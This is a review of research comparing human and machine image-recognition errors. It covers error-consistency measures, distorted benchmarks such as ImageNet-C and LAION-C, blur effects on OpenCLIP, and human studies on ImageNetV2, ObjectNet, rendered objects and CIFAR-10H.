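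This pattern has exceptions. At 5% contrast in model-vs-human, people agreed unusually well on which images they could recognise, but their answers to the rest were mostly unrelated. Mild noise and mild blur produce similar EC between people, but noise produces much higher MA. Testing only one distortion, or using only one of the two scores, could therefore misrepresent even how far people agree with each other.

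### The order of model families reverses

The 31 models comprise 13 convolutional networks, nine models that the paper lists as vision transformers, and nine vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. The last group includes versions of CLIP and a similar model called BLIP. For each model $m$ and condition $c$, Xu and colleagues average the model's EC and MA with people to get $a_m^c$, and divide this by the same average between people, $\hat{a}^c$:

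$$\rho_m^c = \frac{a_m^c}{\hat{a}^c}.$$

The ratio is a model's average agreement with people divided by people's average agreement with each other in the same condition, so averages of 0.24 and 0.40 give a ratio of 0.6. The researchers chose one condition per distortion type at each of the two middle difficulty levels and ranked the models by their mean ratio.

| Distortion | Order of model families by similarity to people |
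|---|---|
| Mild (near-OOD) | Vision-language models and convolutional networks ahead of vision transformers |
| Severe (far-OOD) | Vision-language models and vision transformers ahead of convolutional networks |

(A sentence in the paper's introduction reverses the positions of convolutional networks and transformers, but the abstract and the detailed results agree with this table.)

Averaging over all strengths would hide this reversal, and testing only mild or only severe distortion would give a one-sided picture of which design makes more human-like errors. No model came close to human–human agreement at either strength. Four commercial models did reach human–human agreement on silhouettes in the 2026 study, but the two results are compatible because the newer study of distortions tested older models and didn't include silhouettes.

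Xu and colleagues attribute the reversal to convolutional networks relying heavily on texture and transformers relying on it less. In a mildly distorted image, texture and shape usually still point to the same class, so a network that uses texture may fail on much the same images as a person who uses shape. Severe distortion destroys texture before coarse shape, which transformers can still use.

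Differences in accuracy could produce the same reversal. Suppose a person and a convolutional network are each right on 80% of mildly distorted images, and a transformer is right on 95%. The convolutional network's EC with the person could be as high as 1, but the transformer's couldn't exceed about 0.35. Now suppose that under severe distortion the person and the transformer are each right on 40% of images, and the convolutional network on 10%. The transformer's EC with the person could then reach 1, while the convolutional network's couldn't exceed about 0.29. These numbers are invented, but the paper's results show a similar pattern, with models usually more accurate than people on the easiest images and people often more accurate than models under severe blur.

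Dividing by human–human agreement doesn't remove this problem. As Klein and colleagues point out, two people usually have similar accuracies, so we should expect their EC to be higher. MA is a better check because it uses only images that both systems get wrong. Under severe distortion of every type, convolutional networks also had very low MA with people, so unequal accuracy isn't the whole explanation. But MA would also be low if these networks gave nearly every image the same answer, as ResNet-152 did when it classified noisy images as bottles.

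It's also hard to credit the results to network design alone, because nearly all the convolutional networks and transformers were trained on ImageNet, while the vision-language models were trained on far larger web collections. One of the nine models grouped as transformers, EfficientNet, is a convolutional network, and it was trained on more data than most of that group. There is some evidence that design matters, since vision-language models with a convolutional image encoder did better under mild than under severe distortion, as ordinary convolutional networks did.

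### Images that nobody recognises

Xu and colleagues left the extreme group out of their comparison of models. If people can't recognise anything in an image, their answers are guesses, and there is no human error pattern for a model to match. EC and MA between people were both very low on these images. A model's errors on them therefore can't show that it fails as people do, nor can its correct answers show much about how people see.

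Including unrecognisable images can distort EC in either direction, depending on how researchers combine the results. If they calculate EC for each condition and then average, the unrecognisable conditions pull the average towards zero. For example, if EC averages 0.40 over 54 recognisable conditions and is 0 in the other 11, the overall average falls to 0.33.

If researchers instead calculate a single EC over all the images, the unrecognisable ones can raise it sharply. In the earlier worked example, they raised it from 0.32 to 0.72.

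Other researchers make similar exclusions. The model-vs-human score leaves out conditions in which human accuracy is below 20%. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests ways of changing how models represent images, omits severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the distortion often hides the object. A cut-off based on human accuracy is easier to justify than one based on a fixed severity, since people may still find severity 5 of some distortions easy.

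The reason for dropping such images applies only to comparisons with people. A developer who wants to know how much damage a classifier can tolerate may want to keep them, since models can sometimes recognise an image that people can't.

### A slight blur makes errors more human-like

In 2023, the image generator Imagen set a record for EC with people. It was tested on pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels, which lack fine detail much as blurred pictures do. Jaini and colleagues tentatively linked the record to how Imagen was trained. In 2026, Wolff and colleagues tested whether the loss of detail could explain it.

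The researchers used OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP trained on two billion web images from the LAION collection. They blurred every model-vs-human image, including those that were already distorted, before showing it to the model. They kept the same model and the original human answers, which came from people who had seen the images without the extra blur. In another version of the test, they shrank each image to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged it again.

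| System | EC with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, unfiltered images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, shrunk and enlarged images | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| People, on average | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |

The Gaussian blur is modest, with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels, which halves the contrast of a pattern with about 17 stripes across the image. Yet it raised EC from 0.28 to 0.37 and brought shape bias to the human average. The remaining EC gap to the human average is half the size of Imagen's. Blurring helped almost all the other models tested, and OpenCLIP improved across all types of distortion. With stronger blur, shape bias kept rising but EC fell.

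Shrinking the images was enough to raise OpenCLIP's EC above Imagen's. So a high EC doesn't require a model that generates images, and Imagen's record is no longer good evidence that human vision works like such a model. Imagen's training may still have contributed to its EC, but finding out would require testing Imagen at a higher resolution.

Wolff and colleagues think blur works because it gives the model roughly the image that reaches a person's visual cortex. The eye's optics blur an image, and early processing in the visual system weakens fine detail further, especially when people see a picture for only 200 milliseconds. Vision scientists describe this with the contrast sensitivity function (CSF). For stripes of each width, it gives the inverse of the faintest contrast people can detect, so a high value means that people can see very faint stripes. The researchers scaled this function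 to run from 0 to 1 and compared the result, $S(f)$, with the effect $G(f)$ of a Gaussian blur at each spatial frequency $f$:

$$\mathrm{error} = \sqrt{\frac{\int f^{-2}\,\big(S(f)-G(f)\big)^2\,df}{\int f^{-2}\,df}}.$$

The factor $f^{-2}$ gives more weight to low frequencies, which carry most of the energy in natural images. The best-fitting blur had a width of about 2.5 pixels, the same width that gave the highest EC. When the team used the contrast sensitivity function itself as the filter, EC was 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from the best blur's result. This is fairly strong support, because the function comes from measurements of human vision that were independent of model-vs-human.

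The researchers also used a computer search to find the filter that gives the highest EC. The resulting filter keeps mainly low frequencies and reached an EC of 0.38. This result is weaker evidence because the filter had 12,544 adjustable values and the team fitted it to fewer than 12,000 images, without holding any back for testing. They limited overfitting by penalising large values and smoothing the filter, but the penalty may itself have made the search more likely to discard fine detail that contributed little.

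### What the blurred model's score means

Blurring also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78% to 72%, exactly the human average. Because EC is highest when accuracies are similar, we might suspect that the model simply became worse and therefore easier to match with people. But random mistakes can't raise a positive EC. Suppose a person is right on 70 of 100 images, a model is right on 90, and both are right on 66. Their EC is about 0.18. If the model now loses 20 of its correct answers, the result depends on which ones it loses:

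| Correct answers the model loses | EC with the person |
|---|---|
| 20, spread evenly over its correct answers | 0.11 |
| 10 that the person got right, 10 that the person got wrong | 0.33 |
| 20 that the person got wrong | 0.81 |

To raise EC, blur must therefore mainly make the model misclassify images that it previously got right and that people get wrong. This is a real change in which images the model gets wrong, but it needn't be specific to human vision. Any distortion that makes the hardest images unrecognisable first could have a similar effect, if people also fail on those images. When Wolff and colleagues filtered out low frequencies instead, EC was low, but accuracy also fell drastically. A better control would use noise or reduced contrast, adjusted so that accuracy drops to the same 72%.

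If a simple filter can raise EC this much, we can't treat the score as a fixed property of a model. OpenCLIP had the same weights for both versions of the images, so the filter didn't give it a new way of recognising objects. Its original score of 0.28 reflected both how it recognises objects and a mismatch between the detail available to it and to people. One reading is that earlier studies underestimated how similarly people and models recognise objects, because people's eyes had already filtered the images while the models received them sharp. A less favourable reading is that a good part of EC measures how much fine detail a system receives, and we learn little from that part about how the system recognises objects.

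The CSF explanation also predicts that less blur is needed when people look for longer, because they can make out more detail. Wolff and colleagues didn't test this. With more time, people would make fewer mistakes, many of them from lapses of attention, and would move their eyes around the picture, so their errors would be harder to compare.

### Are the standard distortions still new to current models?

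*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that ImageNet-C is no longer an out-of-distribution test for models trained on web images, and that these models' high scores may come from familiarity with the distortions.

They give three kinds of evidence. When they searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C distortions and related terms, they easily found similar-looking pictures. Models also did uniformly well on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, while their scores varied widely on a new set of more unusual distortions, also called LAION-C. Finally, the researchers compared the collections with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network turns each image into a list of features, and the distance depends on the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of those features in the two collections:

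$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

The search shows that LAION contains blurred and noisy pictures, but not how common they are. The other two results show that LAION-C is harder and alters images more, which doesn't quite establish that its distortions are less familiar. A familiar distortion that destroyed most of an image would also make it hard to recognise and very different from ordinary photographs. The argument is still plausible, because even indirect experience with distortions can matter. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained with SimCLR did unusually well on noisy, low-contrast and high-pass images. Ordinary networks did just as well when trained with the random image changes used in SimCLR, although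 these included neither noise nor high-pass filtering.

Models can still fail on familiar distortions. *Uniformity First* (2025) tested a CLIP model trained on LAION and found that its accuracy drops on ImageNet-C. Mentioning the image's poor quality in the text prompt didn't restore the lost accuracy. In *SwordBench*, CLIP's accuracy fell visibly from severity 3 upward with Gaussian noise and from severity 4 upward with shot noise. So ImageNet-C can still reveal weaknesses in web-trained models, but a good score on it is no longer strong evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar distortions.

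When networks are compared with people, it may even help if the network has already seen the distortions. People have seen fog, darkness and blurred photographs all their lives, so a network that has never seen blur is in some ways a less fair match for them than one that has. Xu and colleagues also point out that nobody can define a person's training distribution.

### Six unusual distortions

LAION-C contains more than 130,000 distorted versions of ImageNet validation photographs, in 16 broad classes and at five strengths. Li and colleagues designed its six distortions to be rare even on the web:

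- **Mosaic** replaces each small tile of the image with a piece of another photograph of similar average colour.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the image sideways and separates its colours.
- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.
- **Geometric shapes** covers the image with up to 1,000 circles, stars and other figures.
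- **Stickers** covers it with up to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs.

The last two hide between about 62% and 93% of the object, depending on the strength.

The team tested 19 students, each on 600 images. Participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds, far longer than the 200 milliseconds in model-vs-human, and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. They practised with other distortions so that they wouldn't get used to the ones in the test. Each participant saw two of the six distortions, so only about six people saw each distortion. The table compares the participants with ResNet-50 and with the most accurate of the models listed individually in the paper, with results averaged over all strengths.

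| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 28.0% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 18.8% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 20.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 23.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 7.0% |

The best models roughly matched the best person on the first three distortions and did far better on the other three. This is good evidence that large models can cope with more than the noise and blur in their training data. But their advantage on stickers and shapes may come from parts of the background that remain visible. For example, a model might recognise a boat from a strip of water between the stickers, a cue that few people would use.

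Li and colleagues confirmed that the distorted images still contain usable information by fine-tuning a large transformer on 336,000 ImageNet photographs with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 67% on stickers and from 45% to 81% on mosaics. But people may not be able to use the same information, and the researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model relied on cues that people don't use.

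The choice of distortions also affected how models ranked. Across 40 models that did reasonably well on ImageNet-C, the rankings on ImageNet-C and LAION-C had a Kendall's tau of 0.66. Ignoring ties, this means about 17% of model pairs swapped order between the two benchmarks.

Li and colleagues also report EC between models and people, giving a range of 0 to 0.4 in the text and 0.15 to 0.45 in the figure caption. They conclude that newer models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like, partly because the range resembles the one from 2021. The evidence for this is thin because each participant saw different images. With only one human answer per image, EC between people can't be measured for comparison, and on such unusual pictures two people might not agree much better than a person and a model do.

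The comparison with 2021 is also doubtful. The researchers describe calculating each model's EC from a single list of human answers, whereas the model-vs-human score averages EC over separate conditions. LAION-C's distortion strengths range from those at which either people or a reference model recognise nearly every image to those at which they perform at chance. If the list combines all these strengths, the mix of easy and unrecognisable images will raise EC even between unrelated systems. A fairer test would show the same images to several people, calculate EC separately at each strength, and leave out the strengths at which people only guess.

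## Do people and models fail on the same natural images?

People and models find some of the same photographs hard, but people who have enough time usually recognise the ones that models get wrong. The evidence is thinner than for distorted images, even though three of the five studies below each collected more than twice as many human trials as model-vs-human. None of the five compares errors image by image on full-size photographs while also measuring how well people agree with each other. The 2025 study by Xu and colleagues can't fill this gap because it had no human answers for its natural images.

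*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) and *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) use ordinary photographs. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) uses tiny photographs from CIFAR-10. The other two studies, *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior* (Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues, 2018) and *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), use computer-rendered objects. These aren't natural images in the strict sense, but they differ in pose rather than in blur or noise.

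| Study | Images | People | What it compares | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues | 2,000 photographs | 5 | Error rates; images that everyone missed | Not reported |
| Mayo and colleagues | 4,771 cropped photographs | 2,647 | Models' error rates on images that people find easy or hard | Not in the main results |
| Peterson and colleagues | 10,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels | 2,571 | Labels given to each image | Measurable only between groups |
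| Rajalingham and colleagues | 2,400 rendered objects on photographic backgrounds | 1,472 | Confused objects; difficulty of each image; wrong answers to it | Yes, from five further people |
| Ollikka and colleagues | 147 rendered objects without a background | 24 | Error rates; which images each system missed | No value in the text |

### Getting people to make mistakes

People make few mistakes on clear photographs, even with ImageNet's 1,000 classes instead of 16 broad ones. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, the best person made about 27 mistakes on 1,000 validation photographs, and the best network made about 45. If these mistakes were unrelated, the person and the network would both get only about one photograph wrong, which would make misclassification agreement (MA) meaningless here.

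Researchers therefore make the task harder, and each way of doing so changes what a mistake means. Peterson and colleagues chose tiny pictures partly for this reason, but such pictures lack detail. Flashing a picture briefly and following it with a mask interrupts visual processing. Fine-grained classes test knowledge as well as vision, because someone can see a dog clearly without knowing its breed. Researchers can also measure time instead of mistakes. *How hard can it be?* (2017) recorded how long people took to decide whether each of 11,540 photographs contained a given kind of object.

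Faulty labels are another obstacle. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), five people judged each proposed label for the ImageNet validation photographs, and a statistical method combined their judgments. This left 3,163 of the 50,000 photographs without an accepted label. Other labels are correct but odd. Shankar and colleagues show a photograph labeled "picket fence" in which the fence is behind a groom and a gown. If a person and a model both answer "gown", the usual scoring counts them as making the same error.

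A few wrong labels can produce a high error consistency (EC). Suppose 30 of 1,000 photographs are mislabeled, and a person and a model both give the true answer for these 30, so they are both marked wrong. On the other 970, each makes mistakes 3% of the time, independently of the other. Their EC is about 0.49, entirely because of the wrong labels.

It is unclear how many photographs have more than one valid label. Shankar and colleagues found more than one for 18% of the ImageNet photographs they reviewed, while Vasudevan and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 40–60%. For ImageNetV2, *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) gives 48%. Annotators differ in what they accept as valid labels, so these figures don't establish that ImageNetV2 is more ambiguous than ImageNet.

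### Error rates on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet

Shankar and colleagues first reviewed the labels. Three of them checked 182,597 predictions that 72 models had made for 40,683 photographs, and accepted every correct one as a label. After a six-month break, the three and two others trained on separate ImageNet photographs and wrote a 400-page guide to the classes. All five then labelled the same 2,000 photographs, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, in mixed order. They could consult the guide and 100 training photographs per class, and took a median of 26 seconds per photograph. An answer was correct if it matched any accepted label.

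| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate person | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| Best network | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |

No labeller's accuracy changed by more than a point between the two sets, while the models lost roughly 5 to 8 points. Each person's change has a margin of error of about 2 points, so people may do slightly worse on ImageNetV2, but probably by much less than the models. The five labellers were unusually well prepared, and three of them had seen the test photographs before. The other two, D and E, had not, and they also did better than the best network on both sets.

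This result is relevant to a dispute about ImageNetV2. Under ordinary scoring, models trained on ImageNet lose 11–14 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of this loss to photographs with several valid labels. This is consistent with Shankar and colleagues, who found a smaller loss when they accepted every correct label. But models still lost some accuracy, while people who saw the same photographs did not.

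The last two columns show how much human accuracy depends on knowing the classes. The least accurate person scored about 92% on all classes and 97% on the 590 classes of inanimate objects, while the best network did slightly worse on the objects than on all classes. Many of the human errors on ImageNet therefore come from dog breeds and other animals that are hard to tell apart, and these errors reveal little about how people recognise objects such as chairs.

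ObjectNet, which shows household objects in random poses, gives a similar result. Models scored about 40–45 points lower on it than on ImageNet, according to figures that *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)* (2023) repeats from the original paper. Cluttered scenes explain part of this gap. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) reports that accuracy rose by 20–30 points when models received only the object rather than the whole scene, but a gap of at least 15 points remained. Some of the objects were also hard for people to recognize, for example in dim light.

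Mayo and colleagues also cropped the photographs and used 50 household classes that are easy to tell apart. People did about equally well on ImageNet and ObjectNet, but models still did worse on ObjectNet.

### Photographs that take people longer

Equal difficulty overall doesn't tell us which photographs are hard. Mayo and colleagues measured this through viewing time. A photograph appeared for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds or for 10 seconds, followed by a mask, and the participant then chose one of the 50 classes. Seven people saw each photograph at each duration. If $a_t(x)$ is the share of them who recognised photograph $x$ after time $t$, its minimum viewing time is

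$$\mathrm{MVT}(x) = \min\{\,t : a_t(x) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}\,\}.$$

If four of seven people recognise a photograph after 50 milliseconds, but only two do after 17, its minimum viewing time is 50 milliseconds. The measure is noisy for a single photograph. If 60% of all people could recognise a photograph at a given duration, there would be about a 29% chance that fewer than half of a group of seven would recognise it.

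Most models were much less accurate on photographs that people needed to view for longer to recognize, so people and models find some of the same photographs hard. The accuracy gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet was also wider on these photographs. As models grew larger, most families improved mainly on the easy photographs. CLIP was the exception, and its larger versions also closed the gap on hard ones.

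But people can take longer to recognise a photograph and still get it right. In a smaller laboratory experiment with 12 participants, people were nearly always right after 10 seconds, even on the hardest photographs. People and models may partly agree on which photographs are difficult even when only the models make mistakes, which EC can't capture.

Photographs that take people longer to recognize are also harder for networks in other ways. A ResNet-50 learned them later in training, settled on its answer in a later layer, and changed its answer after a smaller adversarial change to the pixels. Mayo and colleagues say in their introduction that these three measures explain about half of the variance in human difficulty, but the result they report is weaker. Using all three, they could sort photographs into short, medium and long viewing times with 47.7% accuracy, while guessing would be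 right a third of the time if the groups were equal in size. They found no correlation between viewing time and the factors in ImageNet-X, such as pose and lighting.

The other photographic studies also point to some shared difficulty. ResNet-50 was more accurate on the photographs that Shankar and colleagues typically labelled within a minute than on the full sample, by 2.6 points for ImageNet and 3.9 points for ImageNetV2. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) uses the human answers that Peterson and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10, and finds that as models become more accurate, a growing share of their remaining errors are on pictures that people disagree about. We would expect this if the last errors were mostly on pictures with doubtful labels, so it isn't strong evidence that people and models see in similar ways.

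Of the 2,000 photographs that Shankar and colleagues used, 27 were misclassified by all 72 models and 10 by all five people. Only two photographs were in both groups, but that is more than the 0.1 we would expect if the failures were unrelated. Nine of the ten that people missed show dogs, including both of the shared ones. Up to eight of the 27 that models missed could also show dogs, but even if all eight did, we would expect an overlap of only about 0.3. However, two photographs are too few to support a firm conclusion.

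The same counts give a rough idea of agreement between people. If the five people's mistakes were unrelated, they would almost certainly never all miss the same photograph. They clearly share errors, but this may be because they all find dog breeds difficult.

Twenty-five of the 27 photographs that every model missed, including pictures of a cup and a nail, were recognised by at least one person. So photographs that models get wrong aren't necessarily hard for people. People may make few errors on a set of images chosen because a network misclassified them, such as ImageNet-A, which would leave few human errors to compare with the models' errors.

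### Confused objects and confused images

To get enough human errors, Rajalingham and colleagues rendered 24 kinds of object at random sizes, positions and angles over unrelated photographic backgrounds. Participants saw each greyscale image for 100 milliseconds, then chose which of two objects it had shown, such as a zebra or a dog. The team collected 927,296 trials from 1,472 people and also tested five macaque monkeys. For the detailed comparison, they focused on 240 images with more than 1,400 human trials each. They also tested six published network designs, retraining each network's last layer to recognise the 24 objects.

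They scored performance with the sensitivity index

$$d' = Z(\text{hit rate}) - Z(\text{false alarm rate}),$$

where $Z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A hit is a trial in which the participant correctly chooses "zebra", and a false alarm is one in which they choose it for another animal. This keeps someone who simply likes to answer "zebra" from seeming good at recognising zebras.

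The researchers then correlated the scores of a model $m$ with those of people $h$, and corrected for noise:

$$\tilde{\rho}(m,h) = \frac{\rho(m,h)}{\sqrt{\rho(m,m)\,\rho(h,h)}}.$$

Here $\rho(m,m)$ and $\rho(h,h)$ are the correlations between two random halves of each system's trials. A perfect copy of the average person would score 1. The human–human ceiling comes from five more people, who each completed tens of thousands of trials.

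| Pattern compared with the average person | Five other people | Monkeys | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hard each object is | 0.97 | 0.90 | Within or close to the range of primates |
| Which pairs of objects are confused | 0.94 | 0.77 | Above 0.8 |
| How hard each image is | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Which wrong object is tempting for each image | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

(The last two figures for networks are for Inception-v3, the design most similar to people. Both image-level rows leave out differences between objects.)

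The networks confused much the same objects as people did. People, monkeys and networks all found it hard to tell camels from dogs, for example. But the networks differed from people in which camel images they found hard. Pooling the confusions across images hides this difference.

Dodge and Karam found little correlation between the confusions of people and networks on blurred and noisy images of dogs. The high correlations that Rajalingham and colleagues found could mean that people and networks are more alike on undistorted images. But Rajalingham and colleagues also used far more trials and objects that are easier to tell apart, so we can't tell from these two studies whether the lack of distortion explains the difference.

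The researchers also examined the part of each network's pattern of difficulty that the human pattern could not predict. Networks of different designs shared about 70% of this remaining variation with Inception-v3, compared with 39% for monkeys. Networks therefore differ from people in similar ways on these images, as they do on distorted ones. Changing the training images altered this variation more than changing the design did.

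Imitating the eye's sharper vision at the centre of an image didn't make Inception-v3 noticeably more like people, and neither did training it further on 6.9 million rendered images of other objects. Among the unmodified networks, the more accurate ones were much more like people image by image ($r = 0.97$). This correlation is encouraging, but the networks date from 2012 to 2015, and the link between accuracy and human-like errors later stopped holding on many sets of distorted images.

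### Unusual poses and limited time

Ollikka and colleagues asked whether people also make mistakes when an object is in an unusual pose. They rendered 51 kinds of object upright and rotated, without a background. They used EfficientNet to choose two groups of rotated images, one with poses it recognised and one with poses it got wrong. Viewers chose between two labels, the correct one and one that EfficientNet had favoured.

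Half of the 24 participants saw each image for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150, followed each time by a mask. All of them later saw the same images without a time limit.

| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Average of five vision networks | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
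| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

People did far better than the five networks on rotated objects when they had unlimited time, but hardly better after 40 milliseconds. So whether people appear more robust than models depends on how long people look. Gemini's result shows that by 2024 at least one model could handle unusual poses.

The extra time may let the brain use feedback, which the five vision networks lack. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream’s execution*, started from the same idea and found hundreds of images on which primates do better than networks without feedback. Ollikka and colleagues note that people may also just need time to gather evidence or move their eyes.

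After 40 milliseconds, people and networks had similar accuracies, so unequal accuracy hardly limits EC here. The researchers found that networks agreed with each other significantly more than they agreed with people, and concluded that people recognise objects differently from networks even when they have little time.

Guessing could explain part of this result. With two labels to choose from, someone who recognises 40% of the images and guesses on the rest will be right about 70% of the time. If everyone recognised exactly the same 40%, EC between two people would still be only about 0.29. If a network with 67% accuracy also got all those images right, its expected EC with a person would be no higher than about 0.31. Networks don't guess at random, so they can agree with each other much more closely. The researchers describe people's errors as less predictable than networks', so the human–network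 figure can't be judged without the human–human one. Their significance test also overstates the evidence, because it treats 30 pairs as independent although they come from only five networks and four groups of people.

The two groups of rotated images provide better evidence. The five networks were right on 80% of the poses that EfficientNet had recognised but only 54% of those it had not. People showed no significant difference between the groups, whether or not their time was limited. Random guessing wouldn't hide such a difference in an average over many answers. The comparison is still somewhat biased towards finding similarity among networks, because the wrong label offered had already misled a network.

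In individual images, the researchers saw signs that people relied more on overall structure and the networks more on detail. The networks called a stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people recognised it from its overall structure. People who saw the image for 40 milliseconds had trouble with a jellyfish whose outline resembles a lampshade, while the networks may have recognised it from the markings on its body. But these explanations were proposed after the results were known, and the study didn't vary structure and detail separately.

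### The labels people choose

The two-choice tasks limit which mistakes people can make. Peterson and colleagues let people choose from all ten CIFAR-10 classes with no time limit, and collected 511,400 answers, about 51 per picture. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, gives the share of people who chose each label for each of the 10,000 test pictures. People largely agree on most pictures, but some lie near the boundary between two classes, such as cat and dog.

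To compare a model's probabilities $p_\theta$ with the human shares $p_{\mathrm{hum}}$ for a picture $x$, the team used cross-entropy:

$$-\sum_{c} p_{\mathrm{hum}}(c \mid x)\,\log p_\theta(c \mid x).$$

Suppose 60% of people label a picture "cat" and 40% "dog". A network that assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.67, the lowest possible value. One that assigns 0.99 and 0.01 scores 1.85. Both networks would answer "cat", so accuracy and EC couldn't distinguish them.

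Ordinary networks didn't reproduce human uncertainty well. Eight network designs fitted people's answers better, and were much less confident when wrong, after training on the share of people who chose each label instead of on single labels. Accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on ImageNet-Far, which uses shrunken photographs of less closely related subjects, such as zebras in place of horses. Training on other labels that spread probability across categories didn't match human uncertainty as well, so the specific ways people disagree seem to matter.

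The pictures are so small that some of this disagreement probably comes from missing detail, as it would with blurred images. The human shares pool many people, each of whom labelled only 200 of the 10,000 pictures. Two participants would have about four pictures in common on average, too few to calculate EC. Researchers could split the answers for each picture into two groups and compare the shares in each, which would give a ceiling for how closely models can match the population. But if 40% of people answer "dog" for one picture, we can't tell whether the same people tend to see dogs in other ambiguous pictures.

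## When is a distorted image the better test, and when a natural one?

Distorted images make it easier to find the cause of a mistake, while natural images are closer to the images a system will process in use. Neuroscientists had a similar dispute in 2005 over how to study cells in the visual system. Their arguments also apply to image classifiers, though less directly than it may seem, because researchers control only part of what a distorted photograph contains.

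### Striped patterns or photographs?

*In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) defends simple artificial stimuli such as bars, points of light and striped patterns for studying the primary visual cortex, where many cells respond to edges at a particular angle. Its main objection to photographs is that many features occur together in them. If a cell responds to a photograph of a chair, the cause may be the vertical edge of a leg or something that usually accompanies such an edge, like a shadow. Separating the two statistically requires assumptions about how the cell works, which is what the researcher wants to find out. With a bar, the researcher can change only the angle.

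They also point out that researchers had made five important additions to the older model of these cells, all found with artificial stimuli. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if most experiments used artificial stimuli, we would expect most discoveries to come from them.

Felsen and Dan (2005) took the other side in the same issue, arguing in *A natural approach to studying vision* that natural stimuli are vital for understanding how the brain handles real-world input. Johannes Burge gave some support for this at *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology* (2016), a Vision Sciences Society symposium on the dispute. He said that many models explain responses to artificial stimuli very well but generalise poorly to natural ones. In his own work on depth perception, rules derived from natural images also predicted how people respond to classic artificial stimuli.

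Rust and Movshon accept that natural images are the final test of any model. But they argue that if a model fails that test, the failure doesn't show what is missing, and researchers have to go back to artificial stimuli to find out. Dan and Rust also agreed on the goal when they co-wrote *Do we know what the early visual system does?* (2005) with Carandini, Demb and others. They said that we will know what the visual system does once we can predict its responses to arbitrary stimuli, including natural ones. So the two sides disagree mainly about which images to use while building a model.

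Researchers have less control over a blurred photograph of a chair than over a bar, however, because they set the blur but not the chair, the room or the light. Rust and Movshon's argument therefore supports comparing a photograph with its blurred copy, but gives less support to conclusions from blurred photographs alone. Distorted photographs risk the problem that Jenny Read, who studies vision in praying mantises, described to the symposium. She said her compromise stimuli are sometimes natural enough to contain confounds but too artificial to be realistic.

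### Good predictions from the wrong mechanism

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar argument to neural networks. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one property of an image to test a hypothesis. In what the paper calls a prediction-based experiment, they score how well a network predicts the responses of people or brain cells to images that differ in many ways at once. A high score doesn't show that the network works like a brain. A digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, though their mechanisms differ.

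An experiment in the paper shows how this can happen with networks. Researchers added small patches of pixels to photographs, placed so that their position revealed the class, and trained a network on these images. They then compared the network's activations with recordings from monkeys' visual cortex, checking whether the same pairs of images produced similar responses in both. With some patch positions, the network matched the recordings as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did. The match was best when patches were closer together for classes with more similar recordings, so this is an extreme case. The experiment shows that a good match can come from an irrelevant cue, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

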